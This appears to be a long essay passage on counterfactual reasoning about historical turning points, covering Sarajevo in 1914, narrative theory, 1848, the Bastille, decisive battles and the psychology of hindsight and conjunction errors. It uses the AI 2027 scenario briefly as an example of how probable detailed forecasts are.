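Second-order counterfactuals mainly test persistence, one of the four claims inside a decisive-moment plot. But they can be overused. "Another would have come along" is itself a counterfactual, and it has to meet the same standards as the claim it answers.

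### Sarajevo and the war of 1914

The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is the standard case for these methods, partly because so little had to change for him to survive. Few changes that small could plausibly have had such large effects. One of Gavrilo Princip's accomplices had already thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that morning but failed to kill him. If the car had not taken a wrong turn later, Princip might never have had his chance. Levy judges that, beforehand, the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed.

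A claim that there would have been no war without the Sarajevo assassination needs to define what would have happened instead. Princip might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired, or there might have been no attempt at all. The difference matters because Vienna could have treated a failed attempt as a grievance, but not an uneventful visit. The outcome also needs a definition. "No war" might mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or none among the great powers, and it might refer to the summer of 1914 or to the whole decade.

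In Goertz and Levy's volume, Lebow argues that if the archduke had returned alive from Sarajevo, Europe would have avoided war in 1914 and would probably have become less likely to fight one over time. He argues that three largely independent developments coincided that year. German leaders feared that Russia's growing strength would soon leave them unable to win a war on two fronts. Austria-Hungary was in a domestic crisis and increasingly saw Serbia as a threat to its survival. Russia also had domestic troubles, and its leaders were unwilling to back down again after several diplomatic humiliations. Lebow thinks that if the shifts in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, the Austrians would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or the Germans less willing to encourage them.

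He adds that this combination still needed a catalyst, and that not every incident would have worked. The murder outraged the German emperor, who knew Archduke Franz Ferdinand well and believed in the solidarity of monarchs. It also gave Vienna a grievance that other governments could understand. And it removed Vienna's most powerful opponent of a war with Serbia, because the archduke had repeatedly resisted the generals who wanted one.

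The rule about compatible facts supports Lebow's argument here. If the archduke had lived, he would have gone on giving advice as heir to an 83-year-old emperor. Anyone who argues that Austria-Hungary would have attacked Serbia a year later anyway has to explain how the war party would have overcome his opposition.

William Thompson, another American political scientist, accepts that several chains of causes came together in 1914 and that their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. But he looks at the whole set of rivalries among the European states, including Austria-Hungary's with Serbia and Russia, and Germany's with Russia, France and Britain. As Goertz and Levy explain, his argument suggests that with so many hostile pairs tied together, events like the assassination were bound to occur, and the assassination was only one of many possible triggers. Schroeder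 reaches a similar conclusion by asking what could have kept Europe at peace. He finds that the great powers would have had to change their behaviour in too many ways, all of them difficult.

We can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose that in each year after 1914 there was a probability *h* that some other crisis would start a general war, and that the dangerous period lasted for *n* more years. The probability that war would have come anyway is then

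1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the danger lasted three years, the probability is about 27 per cent when *h* is 10 per cent and about 88 per cent when *h* is 50 per cent. Both values of *h* are invented to illustrate the disagreement between Lebow and Thompson. Lebow thinks that few crises could have done what Sarajevo did and that the danger would soon have passed. Thompson thinks suitable crises would have kept occurring.

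Earlier crises partly support both Thompson and Lebow. Europe had serious ones in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, so Thompson is right that they came often. But none of them led to a general war, which suggests that a crisis alone was not enough. However, Lebow drew up his list of requirements from the one crisis that did end in general war, so some items may have been present without being necessary.

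### The German window

Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion from one part of it. Lebow argues that by 1916 or 1917 Russia would have become so strong that Germany would have had to abandon the Schlieffen Plan, its plan to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. He thinks Germany would then have behaved more cautiously and war would have become less likely. Levy replies in his own chapter of the volume that German leaders could foresee this, so they would have looked for another pretext for war while they still had a chance of winning.

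This is a deliberate second-order counterfactual, and it exposes a weakness in Lebow's argument. His peaceful Europe of 1917 requires German leaders to watch their position decline for three years and do nothing. Lebow himself uses fear of decline to help explain German behaviour in July 1914, so he can hardly ignore it in the years that follow.

I'm less convinced that a pretext would have been so easy to find. <br>

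German generals had urged preventive war for decades, and Bismarck and his successors had always refused. Even if Germany's leaders had wanted war in a new crisis, they would still have needed Austria-Hungary as a willing partner, and probably also a way to make Russia look like the aggressor, since the government wanted the support of the Social Democrats, the largest party in the German parliament.

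Known regularities aren't enough to settle the matter either. Declining powers have sometimes attacked a rising rival before it was too late, but others have not, as with Britain and the United States. Lebow's expectation that weakness leads to caution also has exceptions, such as Austria-Hungary, which was in decline and took an enormous risk in July 1914. Levy says the next step would be to ask whether the other conditions behind Germany's decision in 1914 were likely to last or recur over the following two or three years. Historians can use evidence to make some progress on that question.

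### Many decisions in five weeks

The Australian historian Christopher Clark follows the decisions that came after the assassination in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He prefers to ask how the war came about rather than why, because he thinks asking why leads historians to distant, general causes such as nationalism or imperialism, which then make the war seem unavoidable. In his account, ministers, monarchs, diplomats and soldiers in several capitals misread one another, often without knowing who controlled policy in other governments or even their own. He spreads responsibility for the war widely, whereas many earlier historians had placed most of it on Germany.

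Clark also treats the assassination as more than a pretext, because it changed what leaders in Vienna thought they had to do. He sees signs that the danger of a general war might have been receding before the assassination, and bond investors showed little alarm until late July. This evidence supports Lebow's view that the war was contingent. But in Clark's account, so many decisions led from the assassination to a general war that it is hard to choose one decisive moment.

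Levy's list of necessary conditions leads to the same difficulty. In his chapter, he argues that there would have been no war at all in 1914 without German support for Austria-Hungary, and no world war without Russian intervention. German leaders would not have taken the risk unless they had expected Britain to stay neutral at first. If he is right, a different choice in Berlin or St Petersburg could have prevented the world war, and an early, explicit warning from London might have done so too.

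Levy thinks the last hope of avoiding war was a proposal in late July that Austrian troops occupy Belgrade and stop there while the powers negotiated. But he doubts that a settlement would have survived the next crisis. He judges that a war was already quite likely, though not inevitable, when the archduke died, and he gives more weight to the pressures on the leaders than to their mistakes.

### What the rules can settle

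These tests support the narrow claim about Sarajevo, that a general war in August 1914 would have been very unlikely if the archduke had survived unharmed. The change is tiny, the consequence follows within weeks, and even scholars who stress structural causes agree that the assassination helps explain why war began when it did. The grandest claims are much weaker, because nobody can confidently trace the path from a missed shot to the 1930s, though a Europe without Lenin, Hitler or the Holocaust may well have been possible.

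The claim in between, that Europe would have escaped a general war for the rest of the decade, remains open. We can use the rules to identify the assumptions it needs, but not to estimate how likely another suitable crisis was or how long German leaders would have waited. It seems wrong to treat the war as inevitable, given Lebow's case, or to treat a lasting peace as the obvious alternative, given Levy's.

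The rules also don't determine which cause was most important. Levy compares the problem to a football match in which a player drops what would have been the winning pass. The drop mattered, but so did everything that kept the score close beforehand. The rivalries matter most to someone asking why Europe was so dangerous in 1914, but the assassination at Sarajevo matters most if the question is why the war began that summer.

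The test also depends on what counts as the same war. In 1917, Russia would have had a larger army and better railways, Franz Ferdinand might have been emperor, and Germany might have had a different war plan. A general war then would support the view that conflict was coming, but different countries could have won and different dynasties might have survived.

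## Are turning points found in the past or made by those who tell it?

Whether a general war in 1917 would have been the same war as the one in 1914 depends partly on how a historian describes it. Some philosophers have argued that much more about the past depends on description, including which moments count as turning points.

The American philosopher Arthur Danto made the simplest version of this argument in 1962. Textbooks say that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody could have said so at the time. In May of that year, Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. A careful witness could have recorded everything about the scene except that it started a thirty-year war. Danto called a statement that describes an event by referring to something that happened later a *narrative sentence*. Another example is "The author of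 the *Principia* was born at Woolsthorpe in 1642", which nobody at the birth could have known. Danto argued that even an imaginary "ideal chronicler", who knew about everything at the moment it happened, could not have written such sentences.

Any claim that an event was a turning point is a narrative sentence, because it refers to the new course that followed. The remark in *AI 2027* about the last month in which humans could have kept control is also a narrative sentence.

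Danto thought that to describe an event completely, a historian would have to place it in every story it belongs to, including stories that haven't finished. Historians have to choose among the stories, and he saw an "element of sheer arbitrariness" in the choice.

A recent paper, *What did Danto show?*, accepts the point about narrative sentences but denies that it makes historical knowledge special or doubtful. Witnesses may be unable to give the later description because the future is still open. For the same reason, a biologist who watches a population split in two can't tell whether a new species has begun. Witnesses may instead lack the necessary concept. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours among scratched rocks and moraines in a Welsh valley without noticing that a glacier had left them. In both cases, people can test the description once it becomes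 available. A historian who knows how long the war lasted can still ask whether it would have broken out without the scene at Prague Castle.

This reply is persuasive about truth, but historians can still choose which later event to mention. The same scene can truthfully be described as the beginning of a Bohemian revolt, of a thirty-year war or of the ruin of much of Germany, and each description suggests a different reason for caring about it.

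### One revolution, two plots

Hayden White, an American historian, thought tellers contribute much more than this. In *Metahistory* (1973), he argued that historians turn events into a story by giving them a familiar kind of plot, such as romance, tragedy, comedy or satire. He called this *emplotment*. In his view, the same events can usually support more than one kind of plot, and historians can't determine from the evidence which to use.

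The French Revolution was one of his main examples. Jules Michelet told it as a romance, in which the people awaken, unite and free themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville told it as something closer to a tragedy. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), the French destroy their monarchy and aristocracy in the name of liberty, and end up with a state more centralised than the one their kings had built. Tocqueville argued that royal officials had been taking power from nobles and towns for generations, and that the Revolution finished their work. That makes 1789 less of a turning point in his account than in Michelet's, where it is a new beginning.

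Louis Mink, an American philosopher, summed up a similar view in 1970: "Stories are not lived but told." He thought that life has no beginnings or endings of its own. A meeting between two people becomes the start of a love affair only in the story they tell afterwards. Mink later added that a historian claims more with the whole story than with its separate sentences, so a history can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

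David Carr, another American philosopher, replied in 1986 that people already live in stories. Someone building a house sees each day's work as a step toward the finished house. People constantly imagine how their present actions will look once complete, and they change course when the story stops making sense. Carr thought communities do this too. The Austro-Hungarian ministers of July 1914, for example, acted on a story about their empire's decline.

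Carr's argument is a good answer to the claim that historians impose stories on events that had none. But people are often wrong about how the story they are living through will end. Many soldiers in August 1914 thought they were at the start of a short war. Mink was right that people learn the ending, and so the place of each event in the story, only later.

White argued that because historians select their facts and the past contains no ready-made plots, the plots must be inventions. The philosopher Noël Carroll replied in 1990 that selecting is not the same as inventing. A map leaves out nearly everything in a landscape and can still be accurate. A historical narrative mostly claims that some events led to others, and critics can check whether they did and whether the narrative left out something important. The second check partly answers Mink's worry about true sentences that mislead.

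Tocqueville's history can be tested this way. He spent months in the archives at Tours reading the papers of royal administrators, and he would have been wrong if they had shown nobles and towns still running their own affairs. He also disagreed with Michelet much less than it seems. Tocqueville was writing mainly about administration and Michelet about what the people believed and hoped, so 1789 could have been a turning point in one and not in the other. White himself later conceded, in an essay published in 1992, that the facts could rule out a comic or pastoral history of the Third Reich.

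People who tell a history therefore choose which outcome to follow and over how many years, but after that they can be wrong about whether the outcome changed course.

### How long must a new course last?

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997) that a turning point is a change from one fairly stable course of events to a different one that is also stable. A sharp change that soon fades is only a disturbance. So nobody can call an event a turning point until the new course has lasted long enough to show that the direction has changed.

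A simple calculation gives an idea of how long that might take. Suppose that chance moves a country's growth rate up or down by about 5 percentage points in a typical year. The average over *n* years then contains an error of about 5/√n points. If observers want a change of Δ points to be twice as large as the error before they believe in it, they have to wait about

n = (2 × 5 / Δ)²

years. A lasting rise of 2 points would take 25 years to establish. China's growth was 4.2 points higher after Mao's death than before it, and a change of that size would take about six. This assumes that the old average is well known and that one year's luck doesn't carry over into the next, so in practice the wait would often be longer. Even with monthly data and professional judges, there is a delay. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

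A change that nobody can reverse is a turning point when it happens, even if people notice it only later. In politics, though, people can sometimes reverse a change, and until they have either done so or lost the chance, there may be no fact yet about whether it will last.

The revolutions of 1848 are the best-known case. They began in Sicily in January. In February, Parisians overthrew their king. In March, Metternich, who had dominated Austrian policy for a generation, fled Vienna, and the king of Prussia promised a constitution. An observer in April could reasonably have concluded that the age of absolute monarchy was over. By the end of 1849, armies had defeated the revolutions in Italy, Germany and Hungary. In 1851, Louis-Napoleon, the elected president of the new French republic, overthrew it.

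The English historian G. M. Trevelyan called 1848 "the turning-point at which modern history failed to turn". According to Prospect's *Springtime for Hitler?*, he believed that industry, new technology and growing cities had created the conditions for a transformation. If he was right, slow changes can bring about a crisis without determining how it ends.

By Abbott's definition, a turning point that failed to turn is a contradiction, but Trevelyan's joke also exaggerates. Hawgood (1948), in *1848*, a centenary article in the *Spectator*, called the joke a half-truth and thought the world had been reeling from the revolutions ever since. Lewis Namier, a British historian of the same period, went further. In a lecture quoted in Age of the Sage's *The European revolutions of 1848-1849*, he called 1848 a "seed-plot of history" and said it had determined the course of the following century.

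These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different outcomes. Trevelyan is mostly right about who ruled Europe, but some reforms survived the defeat. France abolished slavery in its colonies in April 1848, freeing about 250,000 people, and never restored it. Austria ended the labour that peasants owed to their lords, and the returning government didn't dare bring it back. Piedmont kept its new constitution, which later became Italy's. Namier's claim, largely about nationalism, is the hardest to assess because nationalism was already spreading before 1848. He would have to show that it would have taken a different form without the revolutions.

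### The Bastille

Participants sometimes change what happens by naming what they are doing, though Abbott's account suggests that naming a turning point is left to later observers. In *Logics of History* (2005), the American historian William Sewell found participants doing this in Paris in July 1789.

On 11 July, Louis XVI dismissed Jacques Necker, a minister on good terms with the new National Assembly, and began to surround Paris and Versailles with troops. The Assembly, whose deputies claimed to represent the nation, seemed to be at his mercy. Parisians went looking for weapons. On the morning of 14 July, they took more than 30,000 muskets from the Invalides, almost without a fight, and then went to the Bastille for gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died. Inside, the crowd found seven prisoners. They killed the commander and carried his head around on a pike.

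The Assembly's minutes for that evening describe the capture as "disastrous news". Deputies feared that the violence would spread and give the king an excuse to crush them. But the king found he couldn't rely on his soldiers. By 16 July, he had ordered the troops away and recalled Necker, and a deputy just back from Paris was praising the city's courage. On 17 July, the king went to Paris and put the rebels' rosette on his hat.

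Three days later, a conservative deputy proposed a general condemnation of political violence. His opponents saw it as an attack on the people who had saved them, and one of them distinguished popular riots from "legitimate and necessary revolutions". On 23 July, after a crowd had murdered two more officials, deputies condemned those killings by contrasting them with the justified violence of 14 July. In nine days, the deputies had come to treat what first seemed a disaster as the founding act of a new order.

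Sewell argues that the deputies had also changed the meaning of "revolution". Until then, the word had meant any great change in the affairs of a state, and it could equally have described the king's attempt to get rid of the Assembly. Afterwards, it could mean that the people had risen up and rightfully replaced their government by force. Sewell treats this new meaning as part of the event. He defines a historical event as a chain of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that permanently changes the structures people live in.

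Sewell accepts that self-interest explains why the Assembly's deputies sided with Paris once the king looked weak. But the need for an ally doesn't explain why their speeches described a crowd as the sovereign people, because another crowd could use the same principle against them. Armed Parisians did so in June 1793, when they surrounded the Convention, the parliament of the day, and forced it to expel more than twenty deputies. One of those expelled was François Buzot, who had argued on 20 July 1789 that citizens might one day have to take up arms again.

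Sewell does not think that words alone were enough. If the king had not given way, the capture of the Bastille would not have produced the new idea of revolution, whatever its captors believed. Smaller accidents also mattered. After killing the commander, the crowd called for the deaths of the captured garrison, until soldiers who had joined the attack asked for mercy. A massacre might have made it impossible for the Assembly to endorse the capture. It is harder to show how much the new meaning contributed to later events, because a bankrupt monarchy and armed, hungry citizens could have produced more uprisings whatever people called them.

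He also acknowledges that the event's dates depend on what the historian wants to explain. He dates it from 12 to 23 July because he wants to explain the new idea of revolution. A historian of the Paris militia, which also began that week, would choose different dates.

### Moments announced as historic

The Bastille shows that people can help to make a turning point by declaring one. That doesn't mean such declarations are usually right. The deputies of July 1789 had authority that much of the country accepted, and the king had already lost control of his army. The revolutionaries of 1848 made similar declarations but lacked the power to back them up. Tocqueville, who was in the French parliament when the crowd burst in that February, felt that people were acting out a play about the French Revolution rather than continuing it. In Austria and Prussia, the armies stayed loyal to the crown.

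A declaration can also have lasting effects when the belief behind it is false. In late July 1789, panic spread through the French countryside as villagers armed themselves against brigands who did not exist. In Sewell's account, deputies misread the reports as a general rising of peasants against their lords. On the night of 4 August, the Assembly abolished feudal privileges, partly to appease the peasants. This changed French villages far more than the panic had.

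When a leader announces a historic moment, it helps to ask what the announcement will lead people to do and whether they have the power to make the change last. The speaker's confidence is poor evidence that the moment will prove historic. Records of past announcements are also poor evidence, because people remember the successful ones and may improve them later. Goethe claimed that on the evening of the battle of Valmy in September 1792, when a French army turned back the Prussians, he told his companions that a new age of world history had begun. He published this thirty years later, when he knew what had followed.

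### Decisive battles

Valmy was one of the battles that the English historian Edward Creasy chose for *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World from Marathon to Waterloo* (1851). According to Spenceley (2025), in *War Classics*, middle-class households kept the book beside the Bible and Shakespeare. Creasy took his standard from an older historian, Henry Hallam, who had written of battles where "a contrary event would have essentially varied the drama of the world" in all its later scenes. This test is demanding because a different result would have to have changed later history permanently.

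The 1900 American edition of Creasy's book added four battles to his list, including Santiago and Manila, where the United States had beaten Spain two years earlier. Nobody could yet have known whether those victories would meet Hallam's test, and few historians would now rank them with Marathon.

Professional historians have largely lost interest in such lists. Yuval Noah Harari, in the *Journal of World History* (2007), examined why the idea had been so popular and whether any of it was worth keeping. He found some merit in treating battles as events that change the course of history and bring a large element of chaos into it, but less in treating them as symbols of long-term developments.

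The battle of Tours in 732, another of Creasy's fifteen, is a good example of a symbol. Edward Gibbon imagined that if the Franks had lost to the Muslim army there, Oxford might have taught the Koran. But Muslim forces held Narbonne, in the south of France, for another 27 years. A great Berber revolt in North Africa and the civil war that overthrew the caliphs in 750 probably did more than the battle to end Muslim expansion in the west. Hastings, by contrast, looks like a case of chaos. King Harold and two of his brothers died there in one day in 1066, which left no English leader strong enough to keep William of Normandy from the throne. Within twenty years, Normans had replaced almost the whole English landowning class.

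Cathal Nolan, a historian at Boston University, made the fullest recent case against the idea of decisive battles in *The Allure of Battle* (2017). He accepts that defeat at Marathon would probably have prevented Athens from becoming a great power, but he thinks it goes much too far to say that two thousand years of Western civilisation depended on the battle. The Persians came back ten years later with a larger army, and the Greeks had to beat them again.

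His main argument is that in most wars between great powers since the seventeenth century, the winning side wore the other down over years through greater resources and endurance. In his essay *Modern wars are won by grinding not by genius*, he points out that Hannibal won at Cannae, Napoleon at Austerlitz and Hitler at Kiev, and that all three lost their wars. He calls Waterloo an anticlimax, because Napoleon had already suffered his decisive defeat the year before. Even if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, he would still have faced the large Austrian and Russian armies on their way to France.

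These examples are strong evidence that a brilliant victory isn't enough to win a long war, but weaker evidence that battles rarely matter, because wars become long only when no early battle ends them. France and Britain could wear Germany down only because they had stopped its army at the Marne in September 1914. A German victory there might have ended the war in the west within weeks, and historians would then not count it as a war of attrition.

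Nolan does not always allow for this. A Hoover Institution review quotes him as writing that no battle "may be fairly said to have decided the outcome of a war". But in a passage that RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017) reproduces, he grants that quick and complete victory was possible when everything went right. Prussia won such a victory over Austria in 1866. It won the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July and had a preliminary peace by the end of the month. Austria never recovered its place in Germany. The battle was decisive partly because Bismarck then asked for no Austrian territory for Prussia, so the emperor had more to lose by fighting on than by making peace.

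## Does knowing or imagining the ending distort judgement?

Readers today know that Prussia won the Battle of Königgrätz, but on the morning of 3 July 1866 the result was uncertain. Many observers had expected Austria to win the war, and the Prussians who attacked that morning made little progress until another of their armies arrived in the afternoon. To judge how likely the victory was, a historian has to set the result aside. Psychologists have spent fifty years testing how well people can do that. They have also tested what happens when people imagine an ending that never happened, or one that is still in the future.

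### The war with the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the standard experiments on this question. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 article), he describes giving students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One passage covered the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in November 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their way of fighting. The British commanders had learned to fight on the plains, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

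One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 read it with an extra sentence at the end, which gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups were told something false. Everyone then estimated, from the information in the passage, how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read this ending |
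|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who thought an outcome had happened judged it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a second group that read about the Gurkhas, students who believed the British had won rated the importance of the officers' late caution at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

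This need not be a mistake, because a result is evidence about how strong the two sides were. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the British began with a 30 per cent chance of winning or a 70 per cent chance. The reader's overall estimate is 50 per cent. If the British then win, the second possibility becomes more credible, with a probability of 70 per cent, and the estimate of their original chance should rise to

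0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

A rise of 8 points would be sound reasoning here, and the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment was not much larger.

His second experiment is better evidence of a bias. He gave 80 other students an ending for each event but asked them to answer as if they hadn't read it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had read no ending, and higher in 13 of 16 cases. The Gurkha war was the exception. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent from comparable students who had not been told of one, and for two of the other endings the estimates were slightly lower among students who had read the ending. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except chance.

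In a third experiment, students guessed what other students, who had not known the ending, would have answered. In 14 of 16 cases, students who knew an ending gave higher guesses than students who did not. Historians do much the same as these students when they ask whether a minister should have seen a war coming.

Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also found it with real events. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Afterwards, when students thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

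Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. The other two failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Other researchers have found hindsight bias with elections, medical cases and legal judgements, so the failures give little reason to doubt that it exists, though they do make 10 points less reliable as an estimate of its usual size.

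Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. If that is right, hindsight supports a decisive-moment plot by making past turning points look easier to foresee than they were. But it also undermines the plot by making the actual outcome look more certain, which leaves less room for a single choice to have changed it. *AI 2027* has no known outcome to create this bias, but its readers may already overestimate how visible such moments were in the past. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who think the past held no surprises may often be surprised by what happens next.

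### Experts and the missile crisis

The obvious remedy is to think hard about what else could have happened. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, tried this with professional observers of world politics. One of their cases was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended peacefully when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles. The experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and the more violent alternatives had been as the crisis went on.

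Tetlock and Lebow then divided the violent endings into more specific ones, according to whether the fighting stayed local, how many people it killed and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The experts' estimates for these endings added up to more than their estimate for violent endings as a whole. With the probability of peace included, the total was well above one, when it should not have exceeded one because only one of the endings could happen.

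This error is easy to make without noticing. Suppose an expert gives peace a probability of 70 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent for everything worse. The expert then considers six kinds of violent ending one at a time and gives each 10 per cent, which seems modest. The violent endings now add up to 60 per cent, and the total with peace is 130. Scaling everything down to total 100 gives the violent endings 46 per cent, but the expert still doesn't know whether 46 is closer to the truth than 30.

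Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of world politics were more likely to deny that history had come close to taking a different course. Many experts surprised themselves when they worked through a particular what-if, but Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into imagining alternative outcomes, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. Tetlock and Lebow advise asking both why an event happened and how it might not have, then adjusting the two answers until they are consistent.

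That is sensible, although it leaves open where the balance should lie. It also applies to the arguments about 1914. A historian who has spent years studying how Franz Ferdinand might have survived may find a peaceful Europe more probable than one who has spent as long studying the arms race, even if both know the same facts.

People also imagine some alternatives more readily than others. Roese (2009), in *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking*, notes that bad or unusual events typically prompt thoughts about what might have been. The wrong turn by Franz Ferdinand's driver was both bad and unusual. It is much less natural to wonder what would have happened if Vienna's routine diplomatic mail had been lost in July 1914, although the answer might matter as much.

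### How an accident comes to seem fated

*From what might have been to what must have been* (Kray, George and colleagues, 2010) found that imagining an event had never happened can make it seem less accidental. In one of the paper's studies, students thought about how they had come to choose their college, and those who also considered how things could have gone differently found the choice more meaningful (summarised in PsyBlog's *What Might Have Been*, 2013). In another, people described a turning point in their own lives, then either imagined life without it or wrote only about the facts. According to a summary from Berkeley on Newswise, only those who imagined life without it came to see the turning point as more fated.

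This can be consistent with what happened to the experts on Cuba, who judged other outcomes more probable as they considered them, because "it was meant to be" is not an estimate of probability. A couple who list all the accidents that led to their meeting may conclude that it was very unlikely and, partly for that reason, that some purpose lay behind it.

In two experiments by the psychologists Burrus and Roese, people were readier to believe in fate when they thought about why they pursued a goal than when they thought about how. They also saw more fate in distant events than in recent ones. Tolstoy had made nearly the same observation about time. The first finding seems to support Christopher Clark's preference for asking how the war of 1914 came about rather than why.

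These experiments concerned people's own lives, and historians have less reason to seek comfort in the events they study. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Good Reason to Dwell on What Might Have Been* mentions later research in which thinking about such alternatives also made people feel more attached to groups and organisations. People who hear how nearly their nation lost its founding battle may become surer that the battle mattered, without learning anything about what a defeat would have changed. Reading two endings of a scenario side by side could make the choice between them feel momentous in the same way.

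### Detailed stories about the future

A forecast has no known outcome to distort it, but it does have a story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, examined how often people break one of the simplest laws of probability, the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. Both groups gave low estimates, but the second group's were higher.

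*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on this experiment, points out that each forecaster saw only one of the statements. Nobody could therefore have taken "a suspension" to mean "a suspension without an invasion". But the same design allows a milder interpretation, in which each forecaster could have been consistent. Poland was under martial law, and the second group's question may have reminded them of a plausible cause that the first group had overlooked. The first group would then have lacked imagination, and the detail about Poland would have helped them.

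The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a broader objection, which Collins examines in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, for example how many people out of a hundred fit a description. This suggests that readers of a scenario should imagine a hundred futures that begin like the present and ask in how many of them the whole story would happen. That question is clearer, but nobody can answer it by counting actual cases.

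Picturing an event can also make people expect it. The psychologist John Carroll tested this during the 1976 US presidential campaign and published the results in 1978 as *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Some participants imagined Gerald Ford winning, and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, each group thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did, though they had received no news about either candidate. Readers of a long, vivid scenario spend much more time imagining its events than Carroll's participants spent imagining theirs, although his experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

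### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of a story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given that all the earlier steps have happened. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is about 35 per cent. For a ten-step story to be more likely than not, its steps need to average about 93 per cent each. Most readers would find a step with an 80 per cent chance quite believable, so they can be convinced by every step of a story that is improbable as a whole.

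Critics have brought this charge against *AI 2027*, but sceptics can misuse the calculation too. Anyone can make a forecast look very unlikely by dividing it into more steps and giving each one an 80 per cent chance. If one step with an 80 per cent chance is split into two, each half should get about 89 per cent, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. People also forget that early steps change the odds of later ones. A company that has built a system able to do most of its research is much more likely to build the next one.

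The best defence of an improbable story is that it may be one of many routes to the same end. Every detailed account of real events would have been wildly improbable in advance, including the true story of Sarajevo, but a European war was a good deal more likely than that. The chance of an ending is

P(ending) = P(story) + P(ending by any other route)

Suppose the ten-step story has an 11 per cent chance of coming true, and the same ending has a 40 per cent chance if any step fails. The ending then has a probability of about 46 per cent, more than four times that of the story. It is therefore also a mistake to reject the ending because the story is too specific.

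This defence creates a problem for a decisive-moment plot, because the more routes lead to the same ending, the less any one decision may matter. Suppose human extinction has a 60 per cent chance if the committee in *AI 2027* votes to continue. If other routes leave the chance at 50 per cent even after a vote to slow down, the vote changes it by only 10 percentage points. If slowing down closes most of those routes and leaves a 10 per cent chance, the vote changes it by 50 points. The ending could be likely and the vote still decisive, but only if most of the routes to extinction pass through that vote or something very like it. A scenario that follows one route can't establish this, so its defenders need a separate argument.

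### Guessing what closed archives contain

Historians can't rerun the past to check their judgement, but they can commit to predictions before they see new evidence. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *American Historical Review* with Tetlock among its nine authors, proposes that historians do this systematically. It calls a prediction about an unknown part of the past a *retrodiction* and argues that historians already make many without admitting it.

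One example is Britain's debt to the United States after the First World War. At least one historian had concluded, without direct evidence, that the issue was settled in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt formed a close relationship. Later research in British and American archives showed that the debt went on causing diplomatic trouble for decades, and Britain has still not paid it.

In the easiest version of the proposal, historians end an article with a paragraph stating what they expect unseen documents to show and how confident they are. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something like this in 2000, when they set out what Soviet records should reveal about the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. Historians could also publish predictions just before visiting an archive, or search older books for guesses that can be checked against newer evidence. Gill and colleagues suggest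 the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm as a possible case. Checking the guesses in his books could help settle whether Marxism improved his understanding of the past, as he believed, or clouded his judgement, as his critics thought.

The most ambitious version is a tournament, modelled on contests in which experts forecast world events. The organisers would collect recently released documents that the participants had not seen, describe the background, and ask what the documents contain. They would record each answer, the reasons for it, and the participant's confidence.

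The article doesn't prescribe a formula for scoring, but forecasting contests often use the Brier score:

(p − o)²

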